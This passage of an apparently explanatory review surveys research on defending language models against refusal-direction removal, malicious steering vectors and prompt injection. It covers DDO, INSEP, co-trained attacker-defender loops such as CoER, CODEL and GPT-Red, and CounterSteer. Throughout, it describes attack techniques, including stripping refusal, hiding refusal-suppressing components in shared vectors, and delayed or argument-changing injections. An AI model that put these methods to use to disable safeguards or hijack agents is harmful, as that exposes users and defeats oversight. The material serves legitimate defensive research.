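The table compares DDO on Llama-3-8B with three defences that retrain the model. The first three columns give the share of harmful prompts that the attacked model answered.

| Defence | One removal | Automated search | Repeated removal, worst round | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
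| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

DDO almost stopped an attacker who removed the direction once. It did less well against the automated search, where RepBend was clearly better. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that retraining spreads refusal over more of the weights, making it harder to get around than edits to a few neurons.

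In the third test, the attacker knew that the model was defended and repeated the estimate up to eight times. Every defence failed on more than half of the prompts in its worst round. However, the attack also reduced the quality of the model's responses. After eight rounds, DDO scored 5.82 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack.

The 65% comes from a different version of DDO, with eight groups of decoys instead of one, so the table overstates what a single model achieved. Using more groups involves a trade-off, because a fixed total strength $B$ spread equally over $k$ directions gives each decoy a strength of only $B/\sqrt{k}$. For example, one decoy of strength 12 becomes four of strength 6. With the same remainder of 4, the limit on the overlap becomes 4/(6 − 4) = 2, which rules nothing out because the overlap can't exceed 1.

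The experiments show the same trade-off. Going from one group to four raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed sixteen. In another of the paper's tests, removing sixteen directions succeeded 39% of the time against a single group, so it is unclear how much the extra groups help.

On five further model families, removing one direction succeeded on at most 8% of harmful prompts. Attempts to find the edited neurons and undo the defence only partly succeeded. DDO modestly lowered Llama-3-8B's scores, from 68.1 to 66.8 on MMLU and from 7.89 to 7.38 on conversation. An additional edit raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 99.2%, but the automated search then succeeded slightly more often, on 22.3% of prompts.

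DDO also protects against some ordinary jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of GCG, which adds a string of characters found by search to the request, from 27.7% to 1.7%. It helped much less against PAIR, which rewrites the request in fluent language and whose success rate fell from 55.1% to 37.5%. Someone hosting the model for others could add a classifier to catch such prompts, but an attacker running their own copy won't use one.

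### Limits that both defences share

Neither defence is built to stop an attacker who retrains the model. After Brugere and colleagues put Llama-3.2-1B through a short course of harmful retraining, its harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it, so the defence made almost no difference. None of the other six defences did much better. Muhamed and colleagues exclude retraining from the attacks they consider. They argue that most people who remove safeguards use ready-made methods that don't require it, and present DDO as a way to make those methods harder to use.

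These defences also depend on the attacker being unable to get the undefended model. The models in both studies are already public in that form, so an attacker can download the original and ignore the hardened version. The same problem arises when a hosting site hardens a model that its developer has published elsewhere. These defences are most useful when the developer applies them before the first release.

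The two studies cannot show which defence is better, because DDO appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their tests and the studies differ in models, attackers and scoring. Results for older defences also vary widely across models and studies. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, removing one direction succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 1.1% of prompts with Llama-3-8B but 77.6% with Qwen3-8B. The same attack succeeded against ReFAT on only 4.4% of prompts with Llama-3-8B, but in the INSEP study ReFAT's average harm score under the corresponding attack was 0.643, worse than with no defence.

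Muhamed and colleagues used published versions of the older defences on Llama-3-8B, while Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence themselves, which may explain part of the difference. Each study also found its own method to be among the best. A developer considering either method would need to test it on the model they plan to use, preferably with an attacker who had no part in building the method.

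### Checking steering vectors before use

An attacker can also weaken refusal in a model on someone else's computer if the owner installs the attacker's steering vector. People who run open models share these vectors, for example to make a model answer in Spanish or write in lower case, and users download them and add them to the model's activations. If a vector also points partly away from refusal, the user weakens the model's safeguards without knowing it.

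In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) tested malicious vectors on two small models, with four advertised effects for each model. The models answered 20–55% of harmful prompts with these vectors, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with honest vectors at the same strength. In most cases, the advertised effect worked about as well as with the honest vector, so a user who tried the malicious one on ordinary prompts would have noticed nothing.

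A user can confirm that the vector was computed correctly from the texts supplied with it, but this does not show that the texts are trustworthy. A language model that screened those texts for signs of harm or tampering flagged only 17 of 960. As with the false bill in the previous section, the individual texts contained little that a recognition gate could detect.

The vector itself is more revealing. The first check removes the part of it that affects refusal:

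$$v' = v - (v^\top \hat r)\,\hat r$$

where $v$ is the downloaded vector and $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 along the direction that suppresses refusal. If $\hat r$ is (1, 0), a vector of (2, 5) becomes (0, 5). The advertised effect should survive if it lies mostly in the remaining part.

Across the eight combinations, this edit removed an average of 82% of the extra attack success. For example, if an honest vector led to harmful answers on 5% of prompts and a malicious one on 55%, a reduction of that size would lower the malicious vector's rate to about 14%. The advertised effect changed by at most 9 percentage points. Because the edit makes little difference to honest vectors, the user can apply it to every file without deciding which ones are malicious.

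The second check is a gate that rejects any vector whose cosine with $\hat r$ exceeds a threshold. The cosine for (2, 5) is about 0.37, so a gate with a threshold of 0.10 would reject it. In the experiments, the honest vectors had cosines between −0.10 and 0.10, while the malicious ones averaged between 0.22 and 0.59.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this gate against an attacker who knew the threshold and built vectors that stayed below it. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a vector for lower-case writing, the attacker's success rate fell from 55% to 5.7%, close to the 4.3% for an honest vector. Even with a threshold of 0.30, the attacker kept no more than 9% of the original gain. The gate probably did well because passing it and weakening refusal require opposite changes to the vector. But this test covered only one model and one advertised effect, and the study included no attack adapted to the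 first check.

Both checks also depend on the user's estimate of the refusal direction. If refusal uses several directions, a file might weaken it through one that the user hasn't measured. On a model protected by INSEP or DDO, the user's estimate could be as unreliable as the attacker's, because these defences work by spoiling that measurement. An attacker preparing a file for such a model might face the same difficulty, but the experiments on the defences and on the file checks did not cover this combination.

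## Training the attacker and the defender together

INSEP re-estimates the attacker's direction in every round of training, and DDO simulates the attack on the model it protects. Both defences therefore train against an attack that responds to them, although that attack follows a fixed formula. Prompt injection has no such formula because an attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways, so several research groups train one language model to write injections and, at the same time, another to resist them. Researchers call this co-training, co-evolution or self-play.

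### What a fixed set of attacks teaches

The case for co-training is that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist little beyond those attacks. Meta-SecAlign was trained on such a set, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always succeeded against it.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo by hand so that the agent could take several reasonable steps before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injection and the tool it misused. This small change raised the number of successful attacks from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against the detector PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, which checks each step an agent takes.

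Training on a fixed list of $n$ attacks makes the defender $D$ minimise an average:

$$\min_D\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(a_i \text{ succeeds against } D)$$

This reaches zero once the defender resists every attack $a_i$ on the list. Co-training aims at something harder:

$$\min_D\ \max_A\ \Pr(A \text{ succeeds against } D)$$

Here $A$ can be any attacker, so the defender has to resist the best one. Since that maximum can't be computed, co-training replaces it with the best attacker that training the second model has produced so far. A weak attacker during training therefore gives only a weak guarantee that the defender will resist others.

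### One round of the loop

Both models learn by reinforcement learning: a model tries something, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the loop that OpenAI uses. In outline, one round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
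2. The attacker writes an injection, often after trying drafts on the defender.
3. The program checks that the injection is one a real outsider could have planted, then inserts it.
4. The defender reads it and carries on with the task.
5. The program checks separately whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the task. It then gives each model a reward and updates both.

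In the earlier example, the user would ask for a summary of Daniel's email, and the attacker might try to get a copy of the inbox sent elsewhere. The defender does well only if it writes the summary and doesn't send the copy.

The third step stops the attacker from earning easy rewards by making changes that someone who can only send an email could not make, such as editing the user's own settings. OpenAI's attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it scores zero if it breaks the rules.

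An attacker is much more efficient when it can test drafts and revise them. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that revised its text after each reply with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised its text succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

### What each side is paid for

The rewards decide what the defender learns, and small differences between them matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained web-browsing agents with a method called ARLAS, in which the attacker tries to make the agent leak private information. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained agents that use email, banking and shopping tools. The two methods pay as follows:

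| Outcome | ARLAS attacker | ARLAS defender | CoER attacker | CoER defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Attack fails, task completed | −1 | +1 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | −1 | −1 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

CoER's attacker gets the 0.05 reward only if its output has the right format. The defender gets −1 if it obeys the attacker, even if it also completes the task.

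Suppose a defender would complete a task safely with probability $s$ and fall for the attack with probability $h$. Its expected reward in CoER is

$$1.2\,s - 0.8\,h - 0.2$$

A defender that gives up at once gets −0.2, so carrying on is better only if $s$ is more than two thirds of $h$. With $s = 0.3$ and $h = 0.5$, carrying on gets −0.24 on average, slightly worse than giving up. In ARLAS, the same defender would get −0.4 on average for carrying on and −1 for giving up. Giving up is never the better choice under ARLAS's rewards. But ARLAS also gives the same penalty for a leak as for an ordinary failure, so an agent that can't complete a task gets no extra penalty for leaking the user's password.

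In Wang and colleagues' game, the attacker and the defender both lose when the attack and the task both fail. The game therefore isn't zero-sum, although they call it that, because in a zero-sum game one side's loss is always the other's gain.

### Why old opponents stay in the loop

Training can cycle if each model faces only the latest version of the other. The ARLAS paper gives the example of an agent that learns to resist one pattern of attack and forgets how to resist an earlier one. The attacker then returns to the earlier pattern, and the agent has to learn that defence again. ARLAS therefore keeps every past version of the attacker and trains the agent against versions chosen at random. The attacker always trains against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of reusing attacks that worked on older agents.

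CoER also keeps old defenders. In 40% of its attacked training runs, the current attacker meets the current defender. Half of the runs pair one current model with an old version of the other, and the remaining 10% use fixed attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this history before the last stage of training, on 1,187 cases:

| Old versions kept | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success on the untrained model |
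|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Attackers only | 28.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Defenders only | 27.6% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Keeping both helped the defender by about two points, a small difference given only one training run of each kind. The attacker gained more, mainly from training against a variety of defenders. OpenAI saw something similar. In its early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. When the attacker trained against nine models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so it had evidently learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

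The attacker's success rate during training is a poor measure of the defender's progress, because both models are changing. In ARLAS, the untrained attacker made the untrained agent leak data in only 2% of unseen web tasks. After both models had imitated larger ones and gone through 15 rounds of co-training, the attacker succeeded in 37%. The agent had improved, since the same attacker succeeded in 55% of tasks against the untrained agent, but the attacker had improved faster. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the defender may have become strong or the attacker may be stuck, and only a test against a fixed opponent can distinguish the two.

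### CoER step by step

CoER trains one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, as the attacker and another as the defender. The environment covers seven kinds of work, including banking and shopping. The attacker can inject text at several points in a single task. It sees what the defender did after each earlier attempt, but not the defender's private reasoning.

The first stage prepares the attacker, because an untrained one rarely succeeds and would receive few rewards to learn from. Zhang and colleagues had two larger models attack the defender, then trained the attacker to imitate 3,995 conversations in which those attacks succeeded. In the second stage, the attacker and defender train against each other with the rewards above. In the third stage, attackers saved from the second stage attack two larger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers kept runs in which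 the larger model completed the task and resisted the attack, added some in which no attack had been triggered, and trained the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 runs.

In the main test, an attacker from the second stage faced each defender. The attacker's weights were fixed, but it could adapt its text to what the defender did during a task. The table gives averages over three rounds of testing.

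| Defender | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Co-trained | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Co-trained, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Co-training alone did only about five points better than training on fixed attacks. The large drop, from 25.8% to 0.2%, came with the demonstrations.

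### How much the loop contributed

To test whether the demonstrations alone were enough, without the co-training loop, Zhang and colleagues trained four defenders. These differed in whether they had been through co-training and whether the attacks in their demonstrations were fixed or came from the co-trained attackers. All four used the same larger models, number of demonstrations and amount of training.

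| Starting point | Attacks in the demonstrations | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Untrained | From co-trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Co-trained | From co-trained attackers | 0.25% | 75.4% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where imitating larger models under fixed attacks, without co-training, cut attack success to 15.0%, compared with 25.8% for co-training alone. The larger models were already hard to attack. The same attacker succeeded in only 0.4% of cases against GLM-5.2, which supplied four fifths of the demonstrations. The defender appears to have learned much of its resistance from a model that already had it, but a developer working on the strongest available model has no stronger model to imitate.

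With the same teachers, the loop still reduced attack success from 15.0% to 0.25%, partly through the better starting point and partly through the better attacks. The exact contribution of each factor is uncertain because each of the four defenders comes from a single training run.

### New attackers against the finished defender

The attacker in the main test came from the same loop that produced the demonstrations, so the score of 0.2% may mean that the defender resists injections in general, or only that it has learned to resist this family of attackers. Zhang and colleagues investigated this in several ways.

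They froze the finished defender and went on training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% and then fell again. This is the right kind of test, but the attacker started from a version that had already been trained alongside the defender. It also had very few successes to learn from, since at a success rate of 0.36%, a batch of 128 attempts contains none about 63% of the time. An attacker with a different starting point might find a weakness that this one missed.

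They also let four saved attackers try each case twice. After eight attempts, the share of cases with at least one success had risen from 0.25% to 5.0%. Without the loop, it was 23.0%.

The most informative test used an attacker from outside the training loop, GPT-5.4. It wrote the injections for AgentLAB, a benchmark with attack goals that CoER's training did not include, and could revise each injection once. The table compares this test with the loop's own attacker and with two sets of fixed attacks, from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of agent tasks.

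| Source of the attacks | Untrained | Co-trained | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoER's own attacker | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| Fixed attacks, AgentDojo | 13.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| Fixed attacks, AgentDyn | 31.8% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentLAB | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

Co-training accounted for nearly all of the drop in GPT-5.4's attack success. The demonstrations almost eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but they lowered those by GPT-5.4, an outside model that could revise only once, by just 16 cases out of 949, a difference that could be due to chance. They also raised the share of tasks the defender finished safely from 70.4% to 77.1%. The gap between the two attackers suggests that the defender learned habits specific to the loop's attackers, which were copies of the same small model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models could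 expose weaknesses that theirs miss.

On the official tests without attacks, the finished model completed about 81% of tasks, the same share as the untrained model. But it completed fewer banking tasks, down from 15 of 16 to 11, and more shopping tasks, up from 7 of 20 to 12.

### Searching for attacks with a tree

CODEL also puts an attacker in the loop, but it finds attacks with Monte Carlo tree search instead of training the attacker. Each task has its own tree. The first branches represent where the injection appears, the next represent the attack method, and the last represent the text, which a large language model writes. The search tries an attack on the current defender and records the result on every branch that led to that attack.

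To choose the next branch, the search gives each one the score

$$\frac{N^{\text{succ}}}{N}\,\tilde\Lambda + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts through that branch, $N^{\text{succ}}$ the number that succeeded, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ the number of attempts through the branch above it. The second term favours branches with few attempts, to a degree set by $C$. The factor $\tilde\Lambda$ measures how late the attack takes effect. If the agent reads an injection at step 2 and first departs from the user's task at step 6 of a ten-step run, $\tilde\Lambda$ is 0.4.

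A branch that succeeds 50% of the time with an average delay of 0.2 has a first term of 0.10, while one that succeeds 30% of the time with an average delay of 0.6 has a first term of 0.18. Because this term multiplies success rate by average delay, an attack that always succeeds immediately scores zero on it. The search therefore concentrates on slow attacks, the kind that got past Meta-SecAlign and TSGuard in the rewriting experiment.

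The delay made the search stronger. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender and let only the search continue, attack success rose from 27% to 66%. Without the delay in the score, it levelled off at about 51%. When they instead froze the attacks and kept training the defender, attack success fell from 40% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, so the defender had almost nothing left to learn from in later rounds.

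The defender receives separate rewards for each step it takes. For safety, it gets +2 for identifying and refusing the attack, −0.5 for an unclear result and −8 for obeying the attack. For progress on the user's task, it gets between −2.5 and +1.2, and badly formatted output brings a small penalty. The researchers chose −8 to make the defender cautious. But before each update, the method rescales each kind of reward across several replies to the same prompt. If three replies earn +2 and one earns −8, the rescaled values are 0.58 and −1.73, and a penalty of −3 would give the same values. The size of the penalty therefore matters only when the replies to one prompt include all three safety outcomes.

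On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, each part of CODEL contributed to the result:

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 63.2% |
| Imitating good examples | 14.4% | 45.6% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 9.7% | 70.4% |
| Plus search without the delay | 7.0% | 75.2% |
| Full method | 4.2% | 77.9% |

As in CoER, imitation reduced attack success more than any other single step, but here it also made the model fail many ordinary tasks. Reinforcement learning restored its performance on those tasks. Replacing the fixed attacks with the search cut the remaining attack success by more than half.

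Yang and colleagues then tested the finished defender on AutoDojo and ASPI, two collections that adapt their injections to the defence under test. Attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, respectively, two to three times the rate on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign, the best of the three rivals on both collections, let through 18.9% and 17.5%. Both collections are built on AgentDojo, where the defender trained, so its lead might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

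### OpenAI's attacker

GPT-Red is by far the largest attempt to train an attacker. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a main GPT-5 model. The tasks include web search, email, calendars, programming, and using a computer through screenshots, as the company's Atlas browser does.

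Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments to check whether the attacker needs to learn. Some defenders trained against a fixed attacker, some against a fixed attacker that could try out draft attacks, and some against an attacker that learned alongside them. The last group became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. Training the attacker alone against a model that didn't change was less useful, because the attacker became good at beating that model and worse at beating others.

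The finished attacker found working attacks in far more scenarios from a public contest of late 2025 than human participants had. GPT-5.1 was the defender in those scenarios. After practising on a simulation, the attacker also reached all three of its goals against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. One of those goals was to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

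OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. That rate is an average over attempts, so it doesn't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker would eventually break. The test also left out the protections that OpenAI's products add around the model. When the researchers replayed the human participants' attacks against GPT-5.6, none succeeded, but these attacks were static and had been written long before the model was trained.

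In a harder test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task kept out of training, such as programming. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each group, and 89% in the best one. Errors in labelling and scoring make a perfect result impossible, but much of the shortfall is probably real. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness remains far from solved.

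The company's main measurements share a weakness with CoER's, because GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and carried out the test. The company hopes that each tougher model will train a better attacker. That would help against outsiders only as long as GPT-Red finds the kinds of attack they would find, and the paper notes that people may discover other kinds.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

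Training a defender against an attacker helps less if the attacker keeps finding the same attack. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two published attack programs by running each against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

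The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both with three new attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful attack broke it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The larger collection produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups.

A gap of eight tasks in 40 could easily be due to chance, so the repeated pattern is better evidence than any single comparison. The researchers also chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

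Their explanation is that once a trick works, the programs reuse it on task after task with new wording. Both programs include a check meant to enforce variety, but it compares wording, and RL-Hammer learned to satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The defender then trains on thousands of versions of a few techniques. The same doubt applies to ARLAS, where the evidence that attacks become more varied comes from a numerical comparison of their sentences.

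The researchers' method, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker a larger reward for using a new one. It then trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average against two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, across the three models tested against them. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training.

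This is a large improvement, but losing one task in ten to 250 tries is still a lot if a program can make them in an afternoon. The attackers ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers accept that attackers with a bigger budget might succeed more often. They haven't compared their program's sorting of techniques with human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety explains the whole gap.

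### Loops for other kinds of attack

Co-training also works on jailbreaks, although success is harder to score. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but answers vary in how harmful they are. OpenAI therefore scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. Two filters prevent cheating. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content, such as a request to translate it, because the reply would tell the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would have.

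In *MAGIC*, an attacker learns to rewrite forbidden requests deceptively while the defender learns to recognise and refuse them. Resistance learned in conversation does not seem to carry over well to agents. Zhang and colleagues tested a MAGIC-trained model on their agent tasks. CoER's attacker succeeded against it in 18.6% of cases, and the model completed only 25.5% of tasks when nobody attacked. The model was older and smaller than theirs, so part of the difference is not due to the training. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same attacker-defender loop to agents across several types of attack and report greater robustness with no loss of general ability.

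### Whether the trained model still recognises attacks

A co-trained model has no separate gate, but it may still learn to detect attacks itself. CODEL encourages this by giving its defender the full safety reward for identifying an attack and refusing it. CoER rewards only the outcome, so its defender can earn the full reward by doing what the user asked, whether or not it detects the injection.

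Zhang and colleagues traced one case that shows the difference. A user asks the agent to buy light bulbs, and the injected text contains an instruction to send out a phone number. The untrained model bought the bulbs and sent the number. After co-training, the model identified the injection as phishing, declined it and bought the bulbs. The finished model bought the bulbs and ignored the injection. This is a single example, chosen afterwards, so it doesn't show how the model usually behaves. If the pattern is common, disguising an injection as harmless text would achieve less, since the model isn't checking for harmful text. An attacker could still try to make the harmful action look like part of the user's task.

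What the defender learns also depends on what the training program can check. ARLAS checks the agent's output only for the user's private details, so its defender is not trained to resist any other harm. Rewarding the defender for refusing the false bill from the earlier example would not help either, because it would learn to refuse correct bills too unless it had another source for the amount.

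## Defences that make no recognition decision

When a recognition gate decides whether a defence runs, an attacker can try to change the gate's verdict. Some researchers have therefore designed defences that don't use a gate. These defences treat all external text the same way, or limit what it can affect, whether or not it contains an attack.

A defence is not secure just because it makes no recognition decision. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers also broke six always-on defences, including prompts that restate the user's task and models trained on examples of attacks. The designs in this section rely on a change inside the model or on provenance, a record of who supplied each piece of text.

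### Finding a direction that controls obedience

CounterSteer, which Russinovich published at Microsoft in September 2026, subtracts a fixed vector from the model's activations on every token that a tool returns. The defence works only if the vector controls whether the model obeys instructions in that text, so he looks for a suitable vector in each model separately.

He starts with pairs of episodes that differ in one property of the injected instruction, which may claim no authority, some authority, or the right to override the user. The episodes also vary the requested action and whether the surrounding context tells the model to obey the passage. He averages the activations over the injected words and subtracts the mean of each group of comparable episodes to remove differences in topic. The candidate direction is the difference in means between injections the model followed and those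 it resisted.

Russinovich then ranks the candidates by whether separate parts of the data give similar directions, and by how well each direction distinguishes injections the model followed from those it resisted at a level of authority he left out of the fitting.

He uses a causal test to choose among the candidate directions. The model must follow fewer injections when the direction is subtracted and more when it is added. It must also keep acting normally, since a model that stopped using its tools would look secure. Four of the five models passed both the subtraction and addition tests. On the fifth, Gemma-4-31B, every test attack already succeeded, so adding the direction couldn't raise the success rate. Adding random vectors of the same size didn't raise the success rate on any model.

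The two directions mentioned earlier that detect attacks without controlling obedience failed this test. Steering along one left the attack success rate at about 30%, and Russinovich concludes that this direction reflects the model's decision without causing it. The other, which tracks whether text reads like the user's, affected obedience in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. Either direction might work in a gate that only blocks text, but a gate that steers along a direction with no causal effect would give no protection even when it recognised the attack.

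### The same push on every token

At a few layers, CounterSteer replaces each activation $h$ in a tool's output with

$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h - s\,\hat d}{\|h - s\,\hat d\|}$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $s$ is the strength. The fraction sets the length to 1, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ restores the original length. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), $\hat d$ is (1, 0) and $s$ is 3, subtracting gives (0, 4), which the formula stretches to (0, 5).

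The edit applies only while the model reads the tool's output. It does not directly change the user's request or the words the model writes. The software that runs the model must locate where each tool result begins and ends, but it does not have to identify which words might be an attack, so an attacker has no classifier to fool. But the edit also alters every harmless result.

Russinovich tested five models on 180 cases from AgentDojo. The last column compares each defended model with the same model undefended, when nobody attacks.

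| Model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Attacks that succeed, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The result for Llama's ordinary tasks means little, because Llama completed only about a quarter of them even without the defence. The 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b depends on converting unusual spaces and dashes in its answers to ordinary ones before scoring, and falls to 85.2% without that conversion. A person might not notice the unusual characters, but they would make exact text comparisons fail.

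The defence reduces performance more when the model has to reason about what a tool returned. When Russinovich gave gpt-oss-20b exam questions inside tool results, the defence lowered its MMLU score from 81.0% to 70.2% and its score on a test of following detailed instructions from 67.2% to 52.0%. Its school maths score stayed at 91.2%. In an earlier run, random vectors of the same size did at least as much damage to ordinary tasks as the fitted vector, so much of the damage probably comes from disturbing the activations at all, and a better direction might not avoid it.

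CounterSteer adds no measurable delay, but it requires control of the machine that runs the model. A developer also has to repeat the fitting and testing for each new model, which took a day for Llama.

### Attacks adapted to CounterSteer

In the test that gave the attacker the most access, Russinovich provided the exact vector and strength and let the attacker compute gradients through the defended gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, so the defence doesn't seem to depend on keeping the vector secret. With so few cases, though, the true success rate could be as high as 13%. The attacker tried only to make the model call a different tool, and used only one kind of search.

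He also replayed 2,018 emails that had beaten the defences in the LLMail-Inject contest, which gave 2,052 episodes because some had succeeded at several levels. None succeeded against CounterSteer, but only 128 succeeded against the same model without it, so nearly all would have failed anyway. The test was also static, as any replay is.

AutoDojo's adaptive attack did better. The defence lowered its success rate after six rounds of rewriting from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama. Most of the remaining successes on gpt-oss-20b came from the texts AutoDojo started with, so rewriting helped little there. Six rounds is few by Nasr and colleagues' standard, and Russinovich did not test a longer attack.

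The defence was weakest against attacks that keep the tool the user wanted and change one of its arguments. For example, the user asks the assistant to email a summary to a colleague, and the injection changes the recipient. Russinovich tried up to 24 wordings on each of 18 samples. At least one wording worked on 13 samples, compared with all 18 when the model was undefended. The same kind of search succeeded on 3 of 18 samples when the attacker wanted the model to call a different tool.

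CounterSteer still lowered the success rate of individual attempts to change an argument from 71% to 30%, but an attacker who can keep trying will usually succeed. Under a stricter definition of success, which requires the attacker's exact text to appear in the call, the search succeeded on only one of the 18 samples.

### Why the strength acts as a limit

Some of the wordings that worked best against arguments were mild and resembled routine corrections. Russinovich fitted the direction mainly on instructions that claimed authority, so it has less effect on text that doesn't. In his tests, CounterSteer reduced the success of authoritative instructions by 65–79%, but reduced the success of plain ones by only 34%.

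An always-on edit has no threshold for an attacker to stay below, but its fixed strength limits what it can stop. In the earlier example, a strength of 3 removed the whole component of (3, 4) along the direction. The state (6, 8) points the same way but is twice as long, so the same subtraction leaves (3, 8), which still has a component of 3 along the direction.

Russinovich checked whether an attacker could exploit this by writing text that produces larger activations. When he weakened the edit by as much as a 25% increase in activation length would, attack success on one set of cases rose from 9.6% to 59.6%. But the most effective text he found increased the length by only 0.6%, so the approach failed. He did not test text written so that its activations have as small a component as possible along the direction to begin with.

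A stronger edit does more damage to ordinary work. On Qwen3-30B, performance on harmless tasks dropped sharply just above the chosen strength. But a very weak edit did worse than no defence on gpt-oss-20b, where attacks on arguments succeeded 92.3% of the time with the edit and 80.8% without it. A developer choosing the strength therefore has to compromise, as a gate's builder does when setting a threshold.

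### Where the model decides to obey

Russinovich sorts injections into three classes according to where the decision to follow them arises.

| Class | Where the decision arises | What stopped it in his tests |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool the attacker chose | In the outside text, as the model reads it | CounterSteer, in most cases |
| Changing an argument of a legitimate call | In the model's own reasoning, as it writes the argument | Only a model trained with SecAlign |
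| Delegated authority | In the user's request, which tells the model to obey the text | Nothing he tested; he recommends tracking provenance |

He supports the second row with linear probes, which used the activations to predict whether the model would use the attacker's value. With activations from the injected words, the probes ranked a successful attack above a failed one 52.7% of the time, close to chance. The figure was 82–90% with activations from when the model wrote the argument. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its reply.

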